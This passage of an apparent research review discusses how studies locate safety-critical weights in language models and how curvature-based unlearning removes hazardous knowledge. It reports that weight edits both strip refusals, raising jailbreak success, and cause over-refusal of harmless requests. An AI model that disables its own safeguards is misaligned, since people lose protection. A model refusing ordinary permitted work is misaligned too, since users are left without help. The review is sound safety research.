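| None | About 0% | 0.58 |
| Top-ranked on refusals, no comparison | Refusals lost | About 0.35 |
| Set difference, 1% to 3% of weights | 70% to 92% | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Set difference, under 1% of weights | 6% to 21% | 0.54 to 0.58 |

Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so random guessing would score about 0.375. When the weights were ranked without the comparison, removing the top-ranked ones therefore left a model that did no better than guessing. Wei and colleagues suggest that its refusals disappeared because it could no longer produce grammatical text.

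The comparison clearly helped, but accuracy still fell from 0.58 to between 0.51 and 0.53, a loss of roughly a quarter to a third of the accuracy above chance. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers searched over many cutoffs and reported the best combinations.

Their measure of attack success adds some doubt because it counts any answer without standard refusal phrases as a success, even gibberish. Accuracy was still above 0.5, so most of the answers were probably coherent, but the measure doesn't show that they were harmful.

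The located set was also large, at 3% of this model, or about 200 million weights. That share is thousands of times larger than the one Orgad and colleagues removed to suppress harmful answers. Before the subtraction, when Wei and colleagues took equally large sets from the two rankings, between about 37% and 54% of the top safety weights were also top utility weights. The overlap was smaller in feed-forward layers than in attention layers.

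Tests on plain requests can miss much of the damage. With less than 1% of its weights removed, the 7B model still refused most plain requests, but at least 94% of attacks that appended an optimised string succeeded. A study of compression or fine-tuning that checks only plain requests could therefore report that a model is safe when its safeguards are much weaker than before.

Wei and colleagues also compared their method with probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. About half of the attention heads in the 7B model could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. For the same loss of refusals, removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers damaged general ability more than removing the weights found by the set difference. A component can carry information about harmfulness without using it to produce a refusal.

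### The two ends of the ranking

Wei and colleagues removed increasing shares of the weights with the lowest safety scores from the 7B model, and accuracy stayed fairly stable. Removing just 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 0.5 and weakened the model's safety. They take this difference as support for their scores.

This result supports the bottom of the ranking, but it is also evidence against the scores being specific to safety. If a score computed on refusals measured only safety, its lowest-ranked weights would include many that the model needs for science questions and common sense, and removing them would have hurt accuracy about as much as random removal did. Accuracy held up, so a low score on refusals must mostly mark weights that the model hardly uses for anything, as Iurada and colleagues' results in image classifiers suggested.

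Among the highest-ranked weights, the score alone can't separate those used for refusals from those used for everything, as the fall to chance accuracy shows.

Wei and colleagues also suggest that the lowest-ranked weights may undermine safety, because removing them made the 7B model slightly more resistant to attacks that manipulate how it samples words. An unsigned score can't support that reading, because a weight that strongly undermined refusals would have a large absolute score and rank near the top. A score near zero means the weight has little effect in either direction. In the 13B model, removing the weights with the lowest SNIP scores again made the model slightly more resistant, but removing those with the lowest Wanda scores made it less resistant.

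### A new score and a wider comparison

In April 2026, Qi and colleagues compared their score, Expected Safety Impact, with SNIP, Wanda and two other methods in eight models. They added noise to the weights each method ranked highest and measured attack success on HarmBench. Their judge counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully complied with the harmful request, so broken text would not count. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in five of the models with noise added to 1% of the weights.

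| Model | Before | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | Expected Safety Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, before safety training | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 13.0 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |

The new score came first in all eight models, and SNIP came second in seven. The older scores were far better than picking weights at random in the Llama models and Mixtral, but barely better in Qwen2.5-14B before safety training.

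The new score scales the gradient differently from SNIP, and it also takes the gradient of a second model's safety rating instead of the loss on a fixed response. Either change could explain why the new score did better, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

There is also a mismatch between the score and the test. Expected Safety Impact is a first-order score, but if the noise has mean zero, as is usual, the first-order effect is as likely to make the model safer as to make it less safe. Write $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of the noise on weight $i$ and $S$ for the safety rating. To second order, the average effect is

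$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta S] \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial w_i^2}$$

This contains only curvature. Attack success rose in every model, so the damage probably came from curvature or higher-order terms, which the score leaves out. The score may have worked because weights with large gradients tend to have large curvature.

Qi and colleagues did not compare against ordinary text when selecting these weights or measure general ability after adding the noise. The strict judge's results are indirect evidence that the models could still write coherent answers. But the top-ranked weights could still support many behaviors, of which refusal is the most fragile.

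### Sparse faults in an on-device model

*How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, from October 2026, uses the set difference to study a practical risk. Models that run on phones and other devices keep their weights in local memory, where hardware faults or an attacker could corrupt them. The study simulates such damage in Llama-2-7B-chat by zeroing weights located with Wanda scores.

| Part of the model | Weights zeroed | Attack success | Accuracy |
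|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not reported | 52.2% |
| All layers | 2.95% | 91% | 47.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.87% | 86% | 49.7% |
| Feed-forward down-projections | 0.19% | 53% | 51.6% |
| Attention output projections | 0.04% | 20% | 52.0% |

Zeroing 0.19% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. This is a much better separation than Wei and colleagues achieved with the larger set, but the accuracy figures come from a deliberately small test collection, on which a difference of this size means little. An attack again counts as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrases.

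The study includes no random or magnitude-matched control, so it can't show how much of the effect depends on the Wanda comparison. Zeroing 13 million weights in the same matrices, chosen by size alone, might also weaken refusals. As the study acknowledges, 13 million is also far too many for a realistic hardware attack. The result is more useful to defenders, who could start by checking the integrity of the down-projections instead of the whole model. The same matrices may not matter elsewhere, since Qi and colleagues found many of their top-ranked weights in attention value matrices.

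### Side effects of a narrow comparison

Researchers can use the same comparison to make a model safer. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weights behind harmful answers by dividing Wanda scores on unsafe responses by those on safe ones. Removing weights gradually from Mistral-7B cut unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17% and lowered a rating of general usefulness from 8.07 to 7.13. Removing a similar number in one pass, spread evenly over the model, lowered usefulness to 2.70 and left 11.2% of answers unsafe.

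The gradual version also made the model wrongly refuse more harmless requests (46.0%, up from 22.7%). The choice of comparison data could explain this. Si and colleagues collected responses to harmful prompts, where a safe response is usually a refusal, so their ratio would favour weights involved in giving any substantive answer. Removing such weights makes a model refuse more often, whether or not the request is dangerous.

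Shapira and colleagues found a subtler side effect when they studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept a user's false beliefs. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models reduced it and left scores on standard benchmarks largely intact, but also made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. The separation looked cleaner than it was because the benchmarks did not test for this ability. The researchers had not used it to choose the weights either.

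### Whether refusals have weights of their own

If refusals and general ability depend on the same weights, a better score can't separate them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues found no separate safety component in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They took the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training and extracted its strongest directions. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

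The directions contained no larger a share of the harmful changes than of the useful ones. Changes along them had unusually large effects in both cases, improving mathematical ability after one kind of training and increasing harmfulness after the other. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained on a mixture and removed these directions from the result, both harmfulness and mathematical ability fell. They conclude that the directions are sensitive in general and have no special link to safety.

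This seriously challenges defences that protect a fixed set of directions. It is weaker evidence against locating weights by removal, because the directions came from differences between models and the tests concerned later training. Wei and colleagues had more success with directions found by comparing a layer's outputs on refusals and on ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B-chat, removing a few of these directions gave attack success between 65% and 71%, with accuracy between 0.57 and 0.59. This preserved general ability better than removing the set difference did, but attack success was somewhat lower. This may be because a single weight often contributes to several functions, and a direction can separate contributions that zeroing the weight would remove together.

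### Where curvature entered

None of these experiments ranked weights by the curvature of a safety loss. SNIP and Expected Safety Impact use only gradients, and Wanda uses only the curvature of a layer's output error.

Li, Yi and colleagues went furthest in this direction by including SparseGPT, which uses the full Hessian of that error. They removed half the weights from the language part of Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text model, using scores computed on ordinary data. Average attack success rose from 1.88% to 3.10% with SparseGPT, 6.36% with SNIP and 14.47% with Wanda. Restoring a few of the removed weights, 2 to 15 per million, recovered 27% to 49% of the lost safety. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, so its smaller increase in attack success may not come from a better ranking.

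*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates curvature on safety data. It measures how far a model has moved from its original refusals on harmful prompts, and approximates the curvature of that distance using a blockwise empirical Fisher matrix. But it uses the result to find sensitive directions, not to rank weights.

In theory, curvature is most useful for scoring weights on ordinary text. A trained model's average gradient is close to zero there, so curvature largely determines how much removing weights would reduce general ability. On refusals, the gradient can be large, and its sign shows whether a weight supports or opposes them. These studies apply the same unsigned formula to both kinds of data when they compute set differences and ratios, so they discard the sign on refusals and leave out the curvature of the loss on ordinary text.

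## Testing whether different data locate the same weights

If a particular set of weights produces a model's refusals, two researchers with different collections of harmful requests should locate roughly the same set. They can check this without removing any weights by scoring the model's weights on each collection, taking the same top-ranked share each time, and comparing the resulting sets.

The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that appear in every set divided by the number that appear in at least one:

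$$\text{IoU}(S_1, \dots, S_n) = \frac{|S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_n|}{|S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n|}$$

It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when no weight appears in all of them.

### Overlap across ten datasets

Li and colleagues tested this in February 2026. They argue that changing a genuine safety region should alter the model's safety without affecting its other abilities, and that different safety data should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had tested the effects on safety and other abilities, but not whether the region depends on the data.

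For each method, Li and colleagues assembled ten datasets of equal size, each covering several kinds of harm. One came from the study that had proposed the method for safety work, and the other nine were samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large public collection. For SNIP and Wanda, each dataset paired 128 harmful requests with refusals, and the located set was the top-scoring 1% to 9% of weights in each matrix. They computed the overlap between the located sets both before and after removing the weights that ranked highest on ordinary instructions. The ranges below cover several models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

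| Method | Examples per dataset | IoU of ten sets | IoU after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 128 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 128 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 200 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 2,000 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The results for SNIP and Wanda were similar across Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, so the partial overlap isn't limited to one model family. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods seem to find patterns specific to each dataset instead of a universal safety mechanism.

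Another possible cause of NLSR's overlap of 0.01 in Mistral-7B is that the test compares entries of LoRA matrices from separate training runs. A LoRA update is a product $BA$, and for any invertible matrix $R$, the pair $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ gives the same product. Two runs could therefore change the model in the same way through different matrix entries, and the IoU would not measure that similarity.

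The source of the data mattered more than the particular sample. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recomputed the overlap after subtraction. Adding a PKU-SafeRLHF sample last lowered the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the original study's dataset last lowered it by 23.7%.

They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, and tested whether datasets with more similar requests, as measured by a text-embedding model, located sets of weights that overlapped more. For SNIP and Wanda they did, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. This evidence is limited because five kinds of harm give only ten pairs, which aren't independent, and the SNIP correlations in Llama-2-7B were not statistically significant. SafeNeuron, tested on twelve kinds of harm, gave correlations of only 0.12 to 0.28.

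Locating whole layers instead of smaller units did not remove the dependence on the dataset. SafeLayer looks for a block of neighbouring layers in two stages. The first stage finds where the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests begin to diverge, and all ten datasets gave the same middle layers. The second stage scales the weights of a candidate block and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The block's upper edge should be where scaling has the largest effect on this count.

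Li and colleagues could not reproduce this second stage. The original evaluation code was unavailable, so they counted refusals with keywords and with GPT-4, which agreed closely with a human judge. Neither count matched the published figure for the unmodified Llama-2 model. Across three sets of questions, the peaks in Llama-2 fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, so they did not identify a single edge.

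### Reading the numbers

Two random sets that each contain 1% of a model's weights have an IoU of about 0.005, since they share 0.01% of the weights and together cover 1.99%. For ten such sets, the expected IoU is about $10^{-19}$. SNIP's IoU of 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B is therefore far above chance, and the scores clearly reflect something that the datasets have in common.

An IoU across ten sets is also a strict measure. Suppose each set has 100 weights, of which 80 appear in all ten sets and 20 appear in no other set. The intersection has 80 weights and the union has 280, so the IoU is 0.29, the same as SNIP's, although any two of the sets have an IoU of 0.67. An IoU of 0.29 across ten sets of equal size means that between 31% and 80% of each set appears in all the others. For Wanda's IoU of 0.57, at the same cutoff, the range is 60% to 93%.

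The same example shows why subtraction lowers the overlap. If 60 of the 80 shared weights are generally useful, subtracting them leaves 20 shared weights in a union of 220, and the IoU falls to 0.09. It falls because much of the agreement came from weights that have no special connection to safety, not because the scores have become noisier.

Partial overlap is less of a problem for a defender who only wants to freeze weights than for someone who wants to make a small edit, which requires the sets to agree. The defender can freeze every weight that appears in any of the sets. With SNIP's top 1% in Llama-2-7B, the union of all ten sets covers at most 2.8% of the weights, although a new kind of request could add more.

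Smaller sets overlapped less. In Llama-2-7B, the IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% to 0.42 for the top 9% with SNIP, and from 0.57 to 0.72 with Wanda. If the trend continues below 1%, the sets that Orgad and colleagues removed, which were at least a thousand times smaller, would overlap even less.

For very small sets of weights, a low IoU can be far above chance. Orgad and colleagues located separate sets for producing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful, and detecting harm. They call these sets largely disjoint because every pairwise IoU was below 0.033. But two random sets, each containing 0.001% of the weights, would have an IoU of about 0.000005 on average.

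### Agreement is not accuracy

A magnitude score would always pass this test with an IoU of 1, because it doesn't use the calibration data and so selects the same weights every time. Subtracting the ordinary set from the safety set would show the problem, because the two sets are identical at equal cutoffs and subtraction leaves no weights.

Compression results also show that a stable method can perform badly. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, pruned LLaMA models with five random samples of calibration data. In one model, with two of every four adjacent weights removed, perplexity was 10.94 with SparseGPT, 11.48 with Wanda and 42.13 with magnitude pruning. The standard deviation between samples was 0.23 for SparseGPT and 0.05 for Wanda, while magnitude pruning can't vary because it uses no calibration data. The more stable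 methods therefore had higher, and so worse, perplexity. Some of SparseGPT's variation probably comes from its adjustment of the remaining weights, which also depends on the calibration data, as *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) points out.

Wanda's higher overlap in the safety test may partly reflect the weight sizes in its formula, though Li and colleagues did not test this. A weight's size is the same on every dataset, and the largest input features tend to be large on any text, so Wanda scores may change little between datasets. SNIP scores also include the weight's size, but their gradients depend on the response as well as the prompt. Subtraction reduced Wanda's lead over SNIP from 0.28 to about 0.1 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B, which fits this explanation.

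*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) proposes corrupting the data used in the pruning step to test whether a method still finds a good smaller network. A safety researcher could similarly shuffle the input norms within each layer, separately for each dataset, and recompute the Wanda sets. Any remaining overlap between the sets must come from the weights.

### Why the sets might differ

Partial overlap has at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. The scores may be noisy. The model may have no fixed region, and may refuse different requests with different weights. The region may exist but fade out gradually, so that any cutoff is arbitrary. Or removing any one of several different sets of weights may be enough to disable refusals.

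Removing weights can distinguish between these explanations, which overlap alone can't do. A researcher would locate one set of weights with dataset A and another with dataset B, using larger and larger samples. They would then remove only the weights found in one set but not the other, and measure refusals on both kinds of request.

| Explanation | Overlap between A and B as samples grow | Weights in only one of the sets |
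|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores | Rises towards 1 | Have little effect on either kind of request |
| No fixed region | Stays low | Mainly affect the requests used to find them |
| No sharp boundary | Levels off below 1 | Rank just below the cutoff on the other data, with moderate effects on both |
| Several sufficient sets | Levels off below 1 | Rank low on the other data, but removing them disables refusals there too |

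Nobody appears to have run the whole test, but some evidence covers parts of it. Noise probably contributes to the differences between the sets of weights, since even samples from the same collection gave different sets. Orgad and colleagues found that 412 examples worked better than 128 for scoring weights on ordinary text, and that larger samples brought no meaningful gain. Li and colleagues used 128 for SNIP and Wanda, so repeating their test with 400 or more would be an easy first step.

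Some evidence suggests that safety-relevant weights form a region without a sharp boundary. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. They report high overlap across random seeds and harmful datasets, and attribute the remaining differences to neurons near the selection threshold. Their method uses activations instead of saliency scores, so their result doesn't show that SNIP or Wanda sets differ for the same reason. A gradual boundary would also explain why removing the weights ranked just below the set that Orgad and colleagues located had a similar but weaker effect.

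Orgad and colleagues also found evidence that different kinds of harm share weights. They located weights using one kind of harmful answer, such as malware, after excluding examples that also belonged to the kind they would test on. Removing those weights substantially reduced harmful answers of other kinds, such as hate speech. The sets of weights located using different kinds of harm also overlapped much more with each other than with a set located using trivia questions. But these weights produce harmful answers, and weights that produce refusals may be organised differently.

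The evidence that several different sets of weights are each sufficient to disable refusals is weaker than it looks. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their own signed score and with Wei and colleagues' method, which removed about 2,600 times as many weights. The effects on behaviour were similar, but the two sets overlapped by only 0.02%. If that figure is an intersection over union, the difference in size limited it to about 0.04%, and about half of the smaller set lay inside the larger.

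Li and colleagues suggest some of the same explanations, and add that other neurons might take over the function of a frozen region. They describe their findings as "a diagnosis of the consistency" of existing methods and do not deny that the methods work in particular settings. They measured only which weights the methods selected, and left the relation between overlap and safety to future work.

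### Directions instead of weights

A safety region could also be a set of directions, each involving many weights. In 2025, Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of safety training are not specific to safety. They also compared the weight changes from different kinds of training to test whether any other directions were specific to safety.

They compared the change from ordinary safety training with the changes from later fine-tuning on mathematics and on harmful answers. For each change they kept the directions that held a chosen share of its total size. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such sets of directions, with $k_V$ and $k_W$ columns, the overlap is

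$$\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$, which can be large. For example, it is 0.25 for two 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space.

All the pairs overlapped more than chance, but the changes from mathematical and harmful fine-tuning overlapped most. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should have been between safety training and harmful fine-tuning, because harmful fine-tuning removes the refusals that safety training teaches. The mathematical and harmful changes may have overlapped more because both started from the same safety-trained model, while safety training started from an earlier one. Ordinary safety training also teaches a model to follow instructions,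 which could make the comparison less clear.

Ponkshe and colleagues therefore repeated the test with models they had trained only on safe responses. This time the largest overlap was between the safety and mathematical changes, which started from different models, so a shared starting point can't explain that overlap. The results also held for a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer one response over another.

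Their last experiment measured how much the main directions of the activations overlapped between three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text, using 5,000 prompts from each. The two harmful datasets sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the mathematics problems. A small direction for harmfulness could still exist, because the main directions capture whatever varies most, such as the topic and format of the prompts. Wei and colleagues' accurate classifiers on single attention heads suggest that activations can contain information about harmfulness even when their main directions overlap heavily.

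Later work has mostly accepted this entanglement and looked for ways around it. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that the original coordinates are the problem. Assuming that activations are sparse combinations of meaningful features, it proves that a method using those features can recover the safety directions almost exactly, while one using the raw activations always leaves some error. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites the entanglement and changes the coordinates of the weights themselves to separate safety from learning new tasks.

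*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) supports the conclusion that no single direction is enough. The researchers trained pairs of LoRA adapters for fields such as medicine and law, one with safety examples and one without, and took the difference as the correction that makes an adapter safe. Corrections for different fields had an average cosine similarity of only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an adapter and its own safe version. The correction for a medical adapter is therefore a poor guide to the one a legal adapter needs.

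Orgad and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion by removing weights, and found that how well harmfulness can be separated from general ability depends on a model's training and size. When they allowed accuracy on trivia questions to fall by at most five points, removing weights reduced harmfulness by 92.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but by only 47.5% in the version without safety training. The attack in this test starts the model's answer with compliant words. Among Qwen2.5 models, they could not separate the two at 1.5 billion weights, could do so only with a significant loss of general ability at seven billion, and did best at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model larger than seven billion, so size may explain part of the disagreement.

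Even in the larger models, the separation was incomplete. After the edit, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct began 73% of its answers to harmless financial questions with an apology, which the original model never did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70.1% of the same questions, up from 2.3%.

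## Removing a capability with diagonal and with richer curvature

A researcher who wants to remove a capability can shrink or zero the weights that matter most for it, or move all the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss on the forget set. To choose which weights to shrink or zero, the researcher looks for high curvature on the forget set and low curvature on the retain set. To move all the weights, the researcher divides the forget gradient by the curvature on the retain set, so that the weights that matter most for ordinary text move least. A rough diagonal estimate can be accurate enough for choosing weights but far too inaccurate for this division.

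### Shrinking weights by a ratio of Fisher values

Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues designed for image classifiers, compares two diagonal Fisher values for each weight: $F_i^f$ on the forget set and $F_i^D$ on all the training data. It changes a weight only if the first is more than $\alpha$ times the second:

$$w_i' = \begin{cases} \beta_i w_i & \text{if } F_i^f > \alpha F_i^D \\ w_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\left( \frac{\lambda F_i^D}{F_i^f},\ 1 \right)$$

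Foster and colleagues first considered zeroing every weight with a nonzero Fisher value on the forget set, but this would destroy the model, because most weights have one. They then considered zeroing only the weights above the threshold, but this treats a weight whose ratio is just over the threshold the same as one whose ratio is a hundred times the threshold. They therefore shrink each weight in proportion to its ratio.

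The rule selects weights by the ratio of two diagonal saliency scores, one for each set. Each score is $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i w_i^2$, so $w_i^2$ cancels and the size of a weight does not affect whether the rule selects it. Because the rule uses only the ratio, it can select weights that hardly matter on either set.

With the settings Foster and colleagues used, shrinking a weight is close to deleting it. For most of the ResNet18 experiments they set $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, so a selected weight keeps less than a tenth of its size. For face recognition they used $\alpha = 50$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, which leaves less than 0.2%.

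The rule also fails when the forget set is too large. The training data include the forget set, so if the forget set is a share $s$ of the data, $F_i^D$ is at least $s F_i^f$ and the ratio can't exceed $1/s$. With $\alpha = 10$, the method selects nothing once the forget set reaches 10% of the data. This limit doesn't apply when a safety researcher compares hazardous text with a separate retain set.

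The table shows what happened when Foster and colleagues removed the class "rocket" from models trained on 100 kinds of image. The last column is the success rate of a membership inference attack, an attempt to determine whether the rocket images were in the training data.

| Model | Accuracy on other classes | Accuracy on rockets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, original | 76.3% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
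| ResNet18, retrained without rockets | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| ResNet18, dampened | 74.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformer, original | 88.9% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Vision transformer, retrained without rockets | 90.1% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Vision transformer, dampened | 88.9% | 0% | 1.8% |

The edit changed only 1.7% of the weights. An older method that adds Fisher-scaled noise to every weight left ResNet18 with 1.2% accuracy on the other classes.

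The edit can also remove too much. In another test, the researchers tried to remove the effect of training on sea images from a model that sorts images into 20 broad categories. A ResNet18 retrained without those images still classified 91.5% of sea images correctly, presumably because it had learned the category from similar scenes. The dampened model classified only 75.4% of them correctly.

Foster and colleagues compared dampening with other unlearning methods, but not with other ways of choosing the weights to shrink. Their results show that the whole procedure works on image classes, but they don't show how much the Fisher ratio contributes.

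### From image classes to hazardous knowledge

The same method did badly on a language model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and tested dampening on Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.2% on the biology questions and from 58.5% to 41.5% on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Guessing would get 25% on both, so dampening removed about a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy on the biology questions and about half on MMLU.

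One likely reason is that hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary biology, whereas an image class has its own output. Another possible reason is a poor choice of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$, which, according to *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024), leads either to no forgetting or to a drastic drop in performance. The failure on Zephyr is one result on one model, which is not enough to distinguish these causes from errors in the diagonal Fisher itself.

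*Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (2024) objects that Fisher values require labelled data, and replaces them with the sensitivity of the norm of the model's output. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), this variant also divides each ratio by the largest ratio in its layer, so that layers with large gradients don't dominate the selection. This division is questionable because a gradient scale common to both data sets already cancels in the ratio. It also gives the top weight in every layer a value of 1, so the method could shrink weights in layers unrelated to the forget set.

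### Choosing modules in a transformer

Bao and colleagues, who edit whole attention heads and filters, give each of these modules an on/off switch like the one in SNIP and score module $i$ as

$$s_i = g_i^f + \tfrac{1}{2} F_i^r$$

Here $g_i^f$ is the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the switch, and $F_i^r$ is the diagonal Fisher value on the retain set. The method then freezes 90% of the modules and updates those with the highest scores.

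The score estimates how much the retain loss would rise if the module were switched off, since the forget and retain gradients are equal and opposite at a minimum of the total loss. A head that the model needs for ordinary data can therefore rank high and be among those that Bao and colleagues update, whereas dampening spares such weights. Their choice of score is odd, since they object to pruning criteria on the grounds that these find the parameters that maintain performance.

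For hazardous knowledge, they based the score on the forget loss and combined it with three ways of fine-tuning Zephyr-7B. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, gradient difference also lowers the loss on the retain set, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget set as examples of responses to avoid. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, then on MMLU. The original model scored 64.7% and 58.5%.

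| Fine-tuning method | All modules updated | Modules chosen by forget gradient alone | Modules chosen by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 26.8 / 40.8 | 25.7 / 40.3 | 27.3 / 41.5 |
| Gradient difference | 33.7 / 45.3 | 33.5 / 46.0 | 32.4 / 45.6 |
| NPO | 45.4 / 49.0 | 45.9 / 49.0 | 44.5 / 49.3 |

Within each row, the results differ by less than two points. The fine-tuning method mattered far more than the choice of modules. Every version lost at least nine points on MMLU. The comparison has no row for randomly chosen modules, so even the small gains may not come from the ranking.

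### Zeroing weights and repairing the rest

*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) combines deletion with the adjustment step of Optimal Brain Surgeon. A company that has sent a model to users' devices tells each device to zero the weights that are salient for data the company must remove. The device then adjusts its remaining weights using a blockwise empirical Fisher matrix computed on the user's data. This recovered about 99% of the accuracy on the user's task for a vision transformer and about 70% for OPT-125M, a small language model trained on code.

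Surgeon's assumptions fit this use because the other weights do move after the deletion. But this adjustment could restore part of the removed ability if the two tasks share features, so a researcher has to retest the model on the forget set afterwards.

### Moving every weight

The other approach doesn't select weights at all. Let $g$ be the gradient of an objective that rises as the forget set's outputs become less likely, and let $G$ be the Gauss-Newton matrix on the retain set. For a small step $\delta$, the objective rises by about $g^\top \delta$, and the model's outputs on the retain set change by a KL divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\, \delta$. The step that raises the objective most for a fixed change in outputs is

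$$\delta = \alpha\, \frac{G^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1} g}}$$

and its predicted KL divergence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2$.

The interacting pair from the three-weight network shows how off-diagonal entries help. Suppose each weight has a retain curvature of 4, their interaction is 3.8, and only weight 1 affects the forget objective, so $g = (1, 0)$. With a diagonal or identity matrix, the step moves only weight 1. With the full matrix, it moves weights 1 and 2 in the proportion 4 to −3.8, so most of the side effect on the retain set cancels. For a KL divergence of 0.01, the diagonal step raises the forget objective by 0.07 and the full step by 0.23.

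The same kind of step can also be justified as an approximation to retraining without the forget set. If training has reached a minimum, removing the forget set's contribution to the loss shifts that minimum by roughly $H^{-1}$ times the forget gradient. Influence unlearning, an older method, is based on this argument and makes one such update.

*AI Engram* (2026) proves that subtracting the part of a weight matrix associated with a memory is equivalent to one Gauss-Newton step on the forget loss, if K-FAC is accurate and all of the layer's outputs have equal curvature. The equal-curvature assumption also limits Wanda. The result doesn't carry over to zeroing single weights, because it concerns components that involve the whole matrix.

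### Diagonal updates

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, turned influence unlearning into a repeated update for language models. They use an optimiser called Sophia, which keeps only the Hessian's diagonal:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \text{clip}\!\left( \frac{m_t}{\max\{\gamma h_t,\ \epsilon\}},\ 1 \right)$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $h_t$ is a running average of the estimated diagonal. *Sophia* (2023) refreshes $h_t$ every ten steps to save time. Jia and colleagues apply the update to a loss that combines the forget and retain sets and report that it consistently beats first-order methods.

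The clip limits each weight's step to $\eta$, which protects the update from near-zero curvature estimates. But where the clip applies, the step depends only on the sign of the averaged gradient, so curvature affects the edit only through the unclipped weights.

*On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) uses a simpler diagonal update as a baseline. To remove one training record, the update divides the difference between that record's gradient and the average gradient by the average squared gradient plus 0.01. If the squared gradients of most weights are far below 0.01, the constant dominates the denominator, so curvature has little effect and the update is nearly the same as plain gradient ascent.

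### K-FADE and a comparison of curvature estimates

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, replace the diagonal with K-FAC, which keeps the interactions within each weight matrix. Their method, K-FADE, works as follows:

1. Split the forget set into equal parts, one for each step.
2. Estimate the K-FAC factors on the retain set and invert them, after adding a small constant to the curvature.
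3. Compute the forget gradient on the next part of the forget set.
4. Move the weights by the normalised step, then repeat from the updated weights.

The edit changes only the feed-forward matrices. Including the forget set in the curvature estimate generally made the edit less specific. It makes the weights behind the target knowledge look harmful to change, although those are the weights the edit should change.

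For hazardous knowledge, they also replaced cross-entropy with the margin between the given token's logit and the combined score of the other tokens. This margin keeps a useful gradient even when the model is nearly certain.

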